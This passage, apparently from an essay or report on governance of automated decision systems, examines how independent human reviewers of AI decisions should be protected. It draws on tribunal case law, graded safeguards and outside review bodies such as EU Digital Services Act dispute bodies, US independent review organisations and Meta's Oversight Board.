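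Later review varies most. If an independent tribunal can hear the claimant and replace A's findings with its own, it can cure the defect. If a court can consider only points of law, the claimant may have the same problem as Tsfayo. Even a full rehearing helps only the people who ask for one. Reviewer B wrongly upheld 13 flags. Medicare Advantage patients contested 12% of refusals. If the claimants in B's 13 cases appealed at that rate and all won, the tribunal would correct only one or two of B's mistakes.

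Later review is weakest for reviewers who monitor a system. A claimant can appeal against a demand for €1,000, but will rarely know that a monitor noticed a fault and decided not to suspend the model. The argument for tribunal independence fails for monitors because they do not determine individual rights, even though nobody is likely to correct their mistakes.

Even where all three premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. Someone independent must be able to find the facts, but that person need not be the reviewer. Britain fixed the problem at issue in *Tsfayo* by abolishing the councillors' boards in 2001 and sending their cases to independent tribunals. In every annual report for a decade, an advisory body had recommended abolishing the boards.

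Claimants also cannot usually insist on a more independent reviewer. In *Adan* (2001), a county court judge sent a homelessness case back to Newham council and ordered it to use a reviewer who met the standards of Article 6. The Court of Appeal held that he had no power to give that order. Under the argument, a public agency can therefore either protect its reviewers or provide an independent rehearing, and the argument supports A most strongly where the agency has done neither.

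### Objections to the extension

Most reviewers do not decide between parties, which is one objection to applying tribunal independence to them. McKenzie had a landlord and a tenant in front of her, while A has a file and a risk score. This is a good reason not to call A a tribunal or to require a formal hearing for every flag, but pressure on A can still do harm. A's employer is one side of any dispute that follows, and the claimant is not there to object if the employer pressures A. *Goldberg* required a neutral official for welfare decisions even though the agency's own staff ran the hearing.

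Deployers can bear legal responsibility for AI decisions without controlling the result of each case. This answers another possible objection, that they must control the reviewers because they are responsible for the decisions. In *Cassidy v. Ministry of Health* (1951), English judges held that a hospital was liable for its doctors' negligence, although its managers could not tell a surgeon how to operate. The benefits agency is responsible for wrongful demands, so it also has a reason to want a reviewer who stops them. It could protect itself against A's mistakes by sending doubtful overrides to someone outside the department that recovers the money.

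The objection about private firms is the most serious legally. Constitutional and human-rights duties mainly bind governments. Pennsylvania law let insurers withhold payment for an injured worker's medical treatment while a reviewer assessed whether the treatment was necessary. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999), injured workers argued that insurers had to give them notice and a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the insurers' decisions were private acts, so due process did not apply to them. A reviewer at an insurer or bank who relied on *Goldberg* would probably lose for the same reason.

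In Europe, a private deployer may have human-rights duties when it carries out public functions, such as reviewing benefit claims for an agency. States must also provide courts that can hear private disputes. Neither rule generally requires a bank to make its own reviewers independent. Legislatures can impose that duty, as the United States did for people who decide claims under workplace benefit plans. The case law on tribunals is therefore a model for new legislation on private reviewers, but seldom a source of existing rights.

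Cost is a further objection. Lord Hoffmann argued in *Runa Begum* that Parliament may limit how much of a welfare budget goes on administration and legal disputes. In *Tomlinson*, the UK Supreme Court raised a similar concern about making welfare procedures too much like a court's. Giving 300 reviewers judicial terms, separate pay commissions and formal removal hearings would be expensive, and the money might come from the budget for claimants.

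The objection defeats full judicial tenure for every reviewer, but not cheaper protections. If 30 of the 300 reviewers change jobs each year and a three-person panel spends three hours checking the reasons for each move, the panel meets for 90 hours a year. That is 270 hours of staff time, or less than two months of one employee's time at seven hours a day. Assigning files at random and paying reviewers a fixed salary cost little more.

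### Safeguards that grow with the decision

The courts in these cases generally treat independence or fair procedure as a matter of degree. In *Matsqui* (1995), quoted at length by the Supreme Court of British Columbia, Canada's chief justice wrote that a tribunal's independence should depend on its nature and the interests at stake. He would have applied a stricter standard to decisions that affect a person's physical security than to property-tax assessments. In *Ali*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the subject of the decision, the procedure for reaching it and the content of the dispute.

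The U.S. Supreme Court used a similar approach in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. It held that officials could stop disability benefits before a hearing, which they could not do with the welfare payments in *Goldberg*. One reason was that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so people who lost them were less likely to be destitute while they waited for a hearing.

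These cases suggest an intermediate position between treating every reviewer as a judge and leaving them all to ordinary employment law. Safeguards should increase with how final the reviewer's decision is, how much the affected person could lose, and how weak later review is. This is a proposal based on the cases, none of which sets such a rule for reviewers of AI decisions.

The last two factors can be combined in a simple calculation. If a wrong decision costs someone *h*, and later review corrects a share *r* of such decisions, the average uncorrected loss is *h*(1 − *r*). If each wrong demand is for €1,000 and 12% are overturned on appeal, the average loss is €880. If clearer letters and a simple appeal form raised that share to 60%, the average loss would fall to €400. An agency that improves appeals can therefore justify lighter protection for its reviewers. However, each person who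 never appeals a wrong demand still loses the whole €1,000, which the average doesn't show.

The safeguards could have three levels:

- **Basic:** the reviewer took no part in the original decision, gives reasons, and does not gain or lose pay or position because of the result.
- **Intermediate:** the deployer also assigns cases at random, gives written reasons for moving a reviewer, and lets someone outside the department check them.
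- **Full:** the reviewer also has a fixed term, can lose the role only on stated grounds after a fair hearing, and works under separate management.

| Reviewer | What the person could lose | Who can reopen the facts | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who checks automated library fines | A few euros | Another clerk | Basic |
| Reviewer A, where a tribunal can rehear the case | €1,000 | An independent tribunal | Intermediate |
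| Reviewer A, where a court can review only the law | €1,000 | Nobody independent | Full, unless the agency adds a rehearing |
| Last reviewer before a family loses its home | The home | Nobody independent | Full |
| Person who monitors a benefits model | Small or large sums for many people | Usually nobody, because few people know of the fault | At least intermediate |

The case law on individual rights gives monitors little support, so the monitor's place in the table depends on a policy judgment. Someone who can stop a faulty model may prevent more harm than A can in a year.

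A graded scheme would be weak if deployers chose the level for their own reviewers, because they would have an incentive to describe the stakes as low and their complaints forms as effective. Legislators or a regulator should assign the levels instead, using facts that an outsider can check, such as the sum in dispute and whether an independent body can rehear the evidence. The *Jackler* test would also work against the scheme in a US federal agency, because having the final say could make A easier to dismiss.

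A starts in the middle of this scale. A's overrides are final, but the claimant can still contest a flag that A upholds. The loss of €1,000 is serious for someone on benefits, though the agency can refund it. A mostly decides simple questions of fact, as in *Tsfayo*, but is a salaried employee with no personal stake, as in *Ali*. The intermediate safeguards would be enough to prevent an unexplained transfer to the call centre.

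A would need stronger protection if the agency began deducting the money from claimants' next payments without waiting for an appeal. The sum would still be €1,000 and the tribunal would have the same powers, but a family could be short of food or rent before a tribunal opened the file. A hearing after the event came too late in *Goldberg* for the same reason.

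## Review bodies outside the organisation that uses the AI

The benefits agency could leave reviewers A and B as ordinary staff and let claimants take disputed demands to an outside body whose members the agency could not dismiss or transfer. This might cost less than protecting 300 reviewers, because the body would hear only disputed cases, and a full rehearing can make up for the first reviewer's lack of independence. Social media companies and American health insurers already answer to bodies of this kind.

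### Dispute settlement under the Digital Services Act

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users take a platform's decision to an outside dispute-settlement body. They can challenge the removal of a post, the suspension of an account, or a refusal to take down a post they reported. Software makes many of these decisions.

A national regulator certifies each body, and the platform has no vote in the process. According to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, requires a body to be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and to have relevant expertise. The body may not link its members' pay to the outcome of a dispute. A certificate lasts up to five years and is renewable, according to the European Commission. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, can withdraw one early if an investigation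 shows that the body no longer meets the conditions.

Platforms pay most of the cost, because Article 21 lets a body charge them fees up to its own costs, while users pay little or nothing. Barata notes in *The Out-of-court Settlement Mechanism under the DSA* that the user also chooses the body. A body that wants more disputes therefore has a reason to please users, whereas the usual worry is that a reviewer will favour the company that brings it repeat business. The cap on fees weakens this incentive but does not remove it.

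The bodies' main weakness is that platforms must engage with them in good faith but need not follow their decisions. In its report for April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe (2026), a certified body in Ireland, counted more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions. It saw the disputed content in only 2,907 of these, and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. In the other 7,378, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Counting these defaults as overturned decisions would raise the rate to 88%, but most of that figure would reflect missing evidence.

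The centre still lacks consistent data on compliance. RTÉ reports that by August 2025 Meta had implemented around half of the decisions it had responded to. Three civil-society groups later brought more than 1,000 disputes over posts that platforms had left up, mostly alleged hate speech. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of these disputes, but knows of only a handful in which the platform then complied.

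### Independent review organisations in American health insurance

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for treatment and rejects the patient's internal appeal, the outside reviewer is usually an independent review organisation, a company that supplies medical reviewers. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the insurer to pay for the review and makes the result binding. The organisation has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases. If the patient wins, the insurer must pay the claim without delay, even if it plans to challenge the decision in court.

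In states with their own qualifying process, the state or an independent body must assign cases at random or by a similar method, and neither the insurer nor the patient may choose the reviewer. Illinois Department of Insurance's *Section 4530.90 Random Selection of IROs by Director* requires a computer to select the review organisation. Iowa's insurance commissioner assigns cases by rotation, and the review organisation then has two business days to check for conflicts of interest (Iowa Legislature (2026)).

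Under the federal process, which applies where no qualifying state process does, the insurer or employer's plan can hire the review organisations itself. It must contract with at least three and rotate cases among them or use another unbiased method. It may not reward them for being likely to support denials. Rotation prevents the insurer from choosing which organisation reviews a particular case, but the insurer still chooses which organisations are in the group. Suppose the three organisations reverse 30%, 45% and 60% of the denials they see, for an average of 45%. If the insurer replaces the one that reverses 60% with another that reverses 30%, the average falls to 35%, even though cases still rotate. A patient could object to such a replacement because the rule requires an unbiased process, but would first have to find out about it.

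The same companies may also want other work from insurers. NAIRO, their trade association, told regulators that its members' reviews are central to internal and external appeals. The federal rule on state processes forbids a material financial conflict of interest with the insurer in the case, which should exclude some of these companies. The rule also requires accreditation by a national body, so an organisation that loses its accreditation can no longer receive cases.

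Few patients take a denied claim to external review. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million in-network claims. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials to their insurers, which upheld 66% of those they reconsidered. At least 5,881 claims went to external review, or roughly one for every 14,500 denials. This ratio overstates how rarely patients use external review, because many denials concern matters, such as missing paperwork, that may not be eligible for it. Still, only 40% of consumers in an earlier KFF survey thought they had a right to external review.

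KFF could not calculate how often the external reviewers reversed a denial, because the government withholds small numbers from the data. KFF also gives no compliance rate. An insurer must obey a decision in the patient's favour, but Facebook does not have to obey one in favour of a user in Europe.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, voluntarily created the Oversight Board, which reviews a small number of its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Under the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other original members. A committee of the board now selects candidates, and trustees formally appoint them. Meta appoints the trustees and pays for the board through an irrevocable trust.

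Members serve at most three terms of three years each, and their pay may not depend on the outcome of cases. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for "content decisions they have made". The clause does not cover a refusal to renew a member's term, which the trustees also control. A could have relied directly on a similar clause if the benefits agency's rules had contained one that also covered transfers.

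Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision on each post unless doing so could break the law, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) records 558,235 appeals in 2024 and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals.

The board says Meta has kept its promise to honour the binding decisions. According to the board's annual report, Meta has implemented, is working on or says it already follows 74% of 317 recommendations. But published evidence shows that Meta has fully implemented 60 and partially implemented 47, together about a third of the total.

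### Why overturn rates do not measure error rates

These bodies' overturn rates, like the alleged 90% reversal rate for nH Predict denials, cover only decisions that people contested. The table shows two invented agencies that each make 10,000 decisions. An outside body hears their appeals and never makes a mistake.

| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
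| Appeals against wrong decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 95 | 400 |
| Appeals that succeed | 51% | 20% |

The second agency makes four times as many mistakes but has a lower overturn rate. At the first agency, 20% of people with a wrong decision appeal, compared with 1% of people with a correct one. At the second, 5% of people appeal, whether their decision was wrong or correct.

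Let *e* be the error rate, *w* the share of wrong decisions that are appealed, and *c* the share of correct decisions that are appealed. A perfect reviewer would overturn *ew*/(*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*) of the appeals. Unless every decision is right or every decision is wrong, this fraction equals *e* only when *w* and *c* are equal. Neither *w* nor *c* can be worked out from the appeals alone.

Appeals Centre Europe's results vary greatly with who complains and about what. Among the decisions it could review, it overturned 84% of those challenged by digiQ, a Slovak digital safety group. For suspended accounts the figure was 35%, from fewer than 150 cases. Neither percentage is the platforms' error rate, because experienced campaigners can select clear violations and people who have lost an account may appeal whatever the reason.

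The Oversight Board adds a second stage of selection, because it looks for cases that could guide future policy. It overturned Meta in 14 of its 20 decisions in 2021, when users submitted more than a million appeals, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s ‘high error rate’ concerns oversight body* (2022). The mix of decisions had changed by 2024, when 31 of the 65 were summary decisions, which the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines as cases where Meta reverses its decision after the board selects them. If the board counts these as overturned, its overturn rate rises even though it and Meta no longer disagree.

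### How a deployer can still put pressure on outsiders

Outside reviewers are harder to punish individually. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, concludes that Meta's Oversight Board has achieved meaningful independence from the company, but doubts its claim to legitimacy. In April 2025 the board criticised Meta for "hastily" dismantling its American fact-checking programme. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a public statement about Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026). An employee who made either statement about their employer would take a much greater risk.

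Meta can still influence the board's future through funding. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Sources quoted in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* say Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts and may stop paying after 2028. They also say Meta has referred fewer cases to the board.

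Nothing public shows that Meta did this because of the board's criticism. The company wants to save money for AI infrastructure, which is enough to explain the decision. Whatever the motive, the board cannot make Meta renew its support. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* points out that Meta cannot take back money it has already committed. The trust therefore protects the current budget, but the board depends on Meta's next contribution much as a reviewer on a renewable term depends on reappointment. The board has also added its co-chairs to the group that manages its budget. The co-chairs help select cases, so people who choose what to examine now have to worry about money too.

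A levy would be safer than voluntary contributions because no single deployer could reduce the outside body's income by withholding its support. A regulator could charge every deployer according to the number of decisions it makes and pay the body from the proceeds.

The deployer also holds the evidence that an outside body needs. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the 4,600 eligible disputes that Appeals Centre Europe received about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube at first supplied nothing, so the centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. After the centre published that figure, YouTube agreed to share data, and the centre has since reviewed 227 YouTube posts that users wanted removed. Publicity evidently helped with YouTube, but it did not have the same effect on Meta.

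American insurers have a stronger reason than online platforms to cooperate with outside reviewers. Under the federal process, an insurer must send its file to the review organisation within five business days. If it does not, the organisation may end the review and reverse the denial. Appeals Centre Europe also finds for the user when evidence is missing, but a platform can ignore that decision, so it puts no pressure on the platform to cooperate.

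### What outside review leaves uncorrected

Outside review, however independent, helps only the people who ask for it. If the agency kept B and relied on outside appeals to protect claimants, the outside body would have to receive and overturn 11 of B's 13 wrong demands, or 85%, for claimants to do as well as they had under A. American patients appeal fewer than 1% of denials. The Cato Institute similarly says that the Oversight Board corrects only a tiny fraction of the errors referred to it.

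Outside review also comes late. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* criticises the Oversight Board because it can take most of a year. Such delays matter more for a benefit payment than for a deleted photograph. An external body could reduce the harm by pausing the agency's demand during the review, but A can stop a wrong demand before the claimant receives it.

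The best argument for an outside body is that its review of a single case can expose a fault in the whole system. In 2021 the Oversight Board found that Meta's software was wrongly removing posts about breast cancer symptoms. Meta introduced a new classifier, a program that sorts posts by content. Over 28 days in 2023, the classifier sent an extra 1,000 such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. In a Colombian case, a human reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. The board's recommendations led Meta to create a team to improve how it manages the bank.

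Appeals Centre Europe leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions. The groups that bring it disputes partly make up for this by collecting the results as evidence of wider problems. A body that reviews benefit decisions should have express power to report patterns it finds and require a response. It might then do some of the work of a reviewer who monitors the system, but only for faults that claimants notice.

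Outside review could also help internal reviewers. If an independent body repeatedly reversed demands that B had upheld, A would have better evidence that overriding similar flags was not careless. But the agency could also tell its staff to uphold doubtful flags, with the excuse that claimants can always appeal. Unless claimants appeal nearly every mistake, internal reviewers still need at least basic protection.

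### Holding an independent reviewer to account

An independent reviewer can be lazy, corrupt or wrong. Someone has to be able to deal with that without gaining control over the results.

Published reasons let outsiders see whether a reviewer applies the same rule to similar cases. The Oversight Board publishes each decision with a plain-language explanation and treats earlier decisions as highly persuasive. Medical cases are harder to publish because they contain private information. American review organisations instead keep written records that a state can inspect. A body that reviews benefit claims could publish its reasoning with names removed, which would also help other claimants with the same problem.

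Mistaken rules are easier to spot in a reviewer's reasons than mistaken facts are. To find factual mistakes, a regulator could have a second reviewer blindly re-check a random sample of decisions, as the benefits agency could do for A and B. Suppose careful people normally disagree in 10% of cases, and the sample contains 50 of one reviewer's decisions. The regulator should expect about five disagreements, and would see eight or more by chance about one time in eight. Fifteen or more would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, and would justify a closer look at the files.

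The Oversight Board circulates a panel's ordinary decision to all its members before the decision becomes final, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. This review can catch a serious mistake before it affects anyone. It is less useful for measuring accuracy, because the members already know what their colleagues decided.

Fixed terms limit how long a poor reviewer can do damage. The Oversight Board's members can serve up to nine years but need the trustees' approval every three. An EU dispute-settlement body needs its regulator's approval at least every five years. In both systems, someone other than the deployer decides on renewal, although Meta's power to appoint the trustees weakens that separation. Protection must also cover the individual reviewers, because an outside body that can freely dismiss its own staff can put pressure on them. For example, a review organisation that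 wants an insurer's business could stop giving cases to a doctor who often reverses denials.

Reviewers should be removed before the end of their term only for misconduct, and someone with no interest in the result should judge whether it occurred. Taking a bribe is misconduct whichever side wins. So is signing decisions without opening the files, which computer logs may prove. Overturning 90% of a deployer's decisions is not misconduct, because the deployer may have been wrong that often or only its worst decisions may have reached the reviewer.

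A reviewer with 15 disagreements in a sample of 50 falls between these cases. The regulator should first show the reviewer the files and ask for an explanation, since the second reviewer may be the one who misunderstood the rules. If the reviewer was wrong, training and another random sample would come next. Removal would be fair if the reviewer then kept ignoring evidence or settled rules. The deployer could submit evidence of this but should have no vote on removal.
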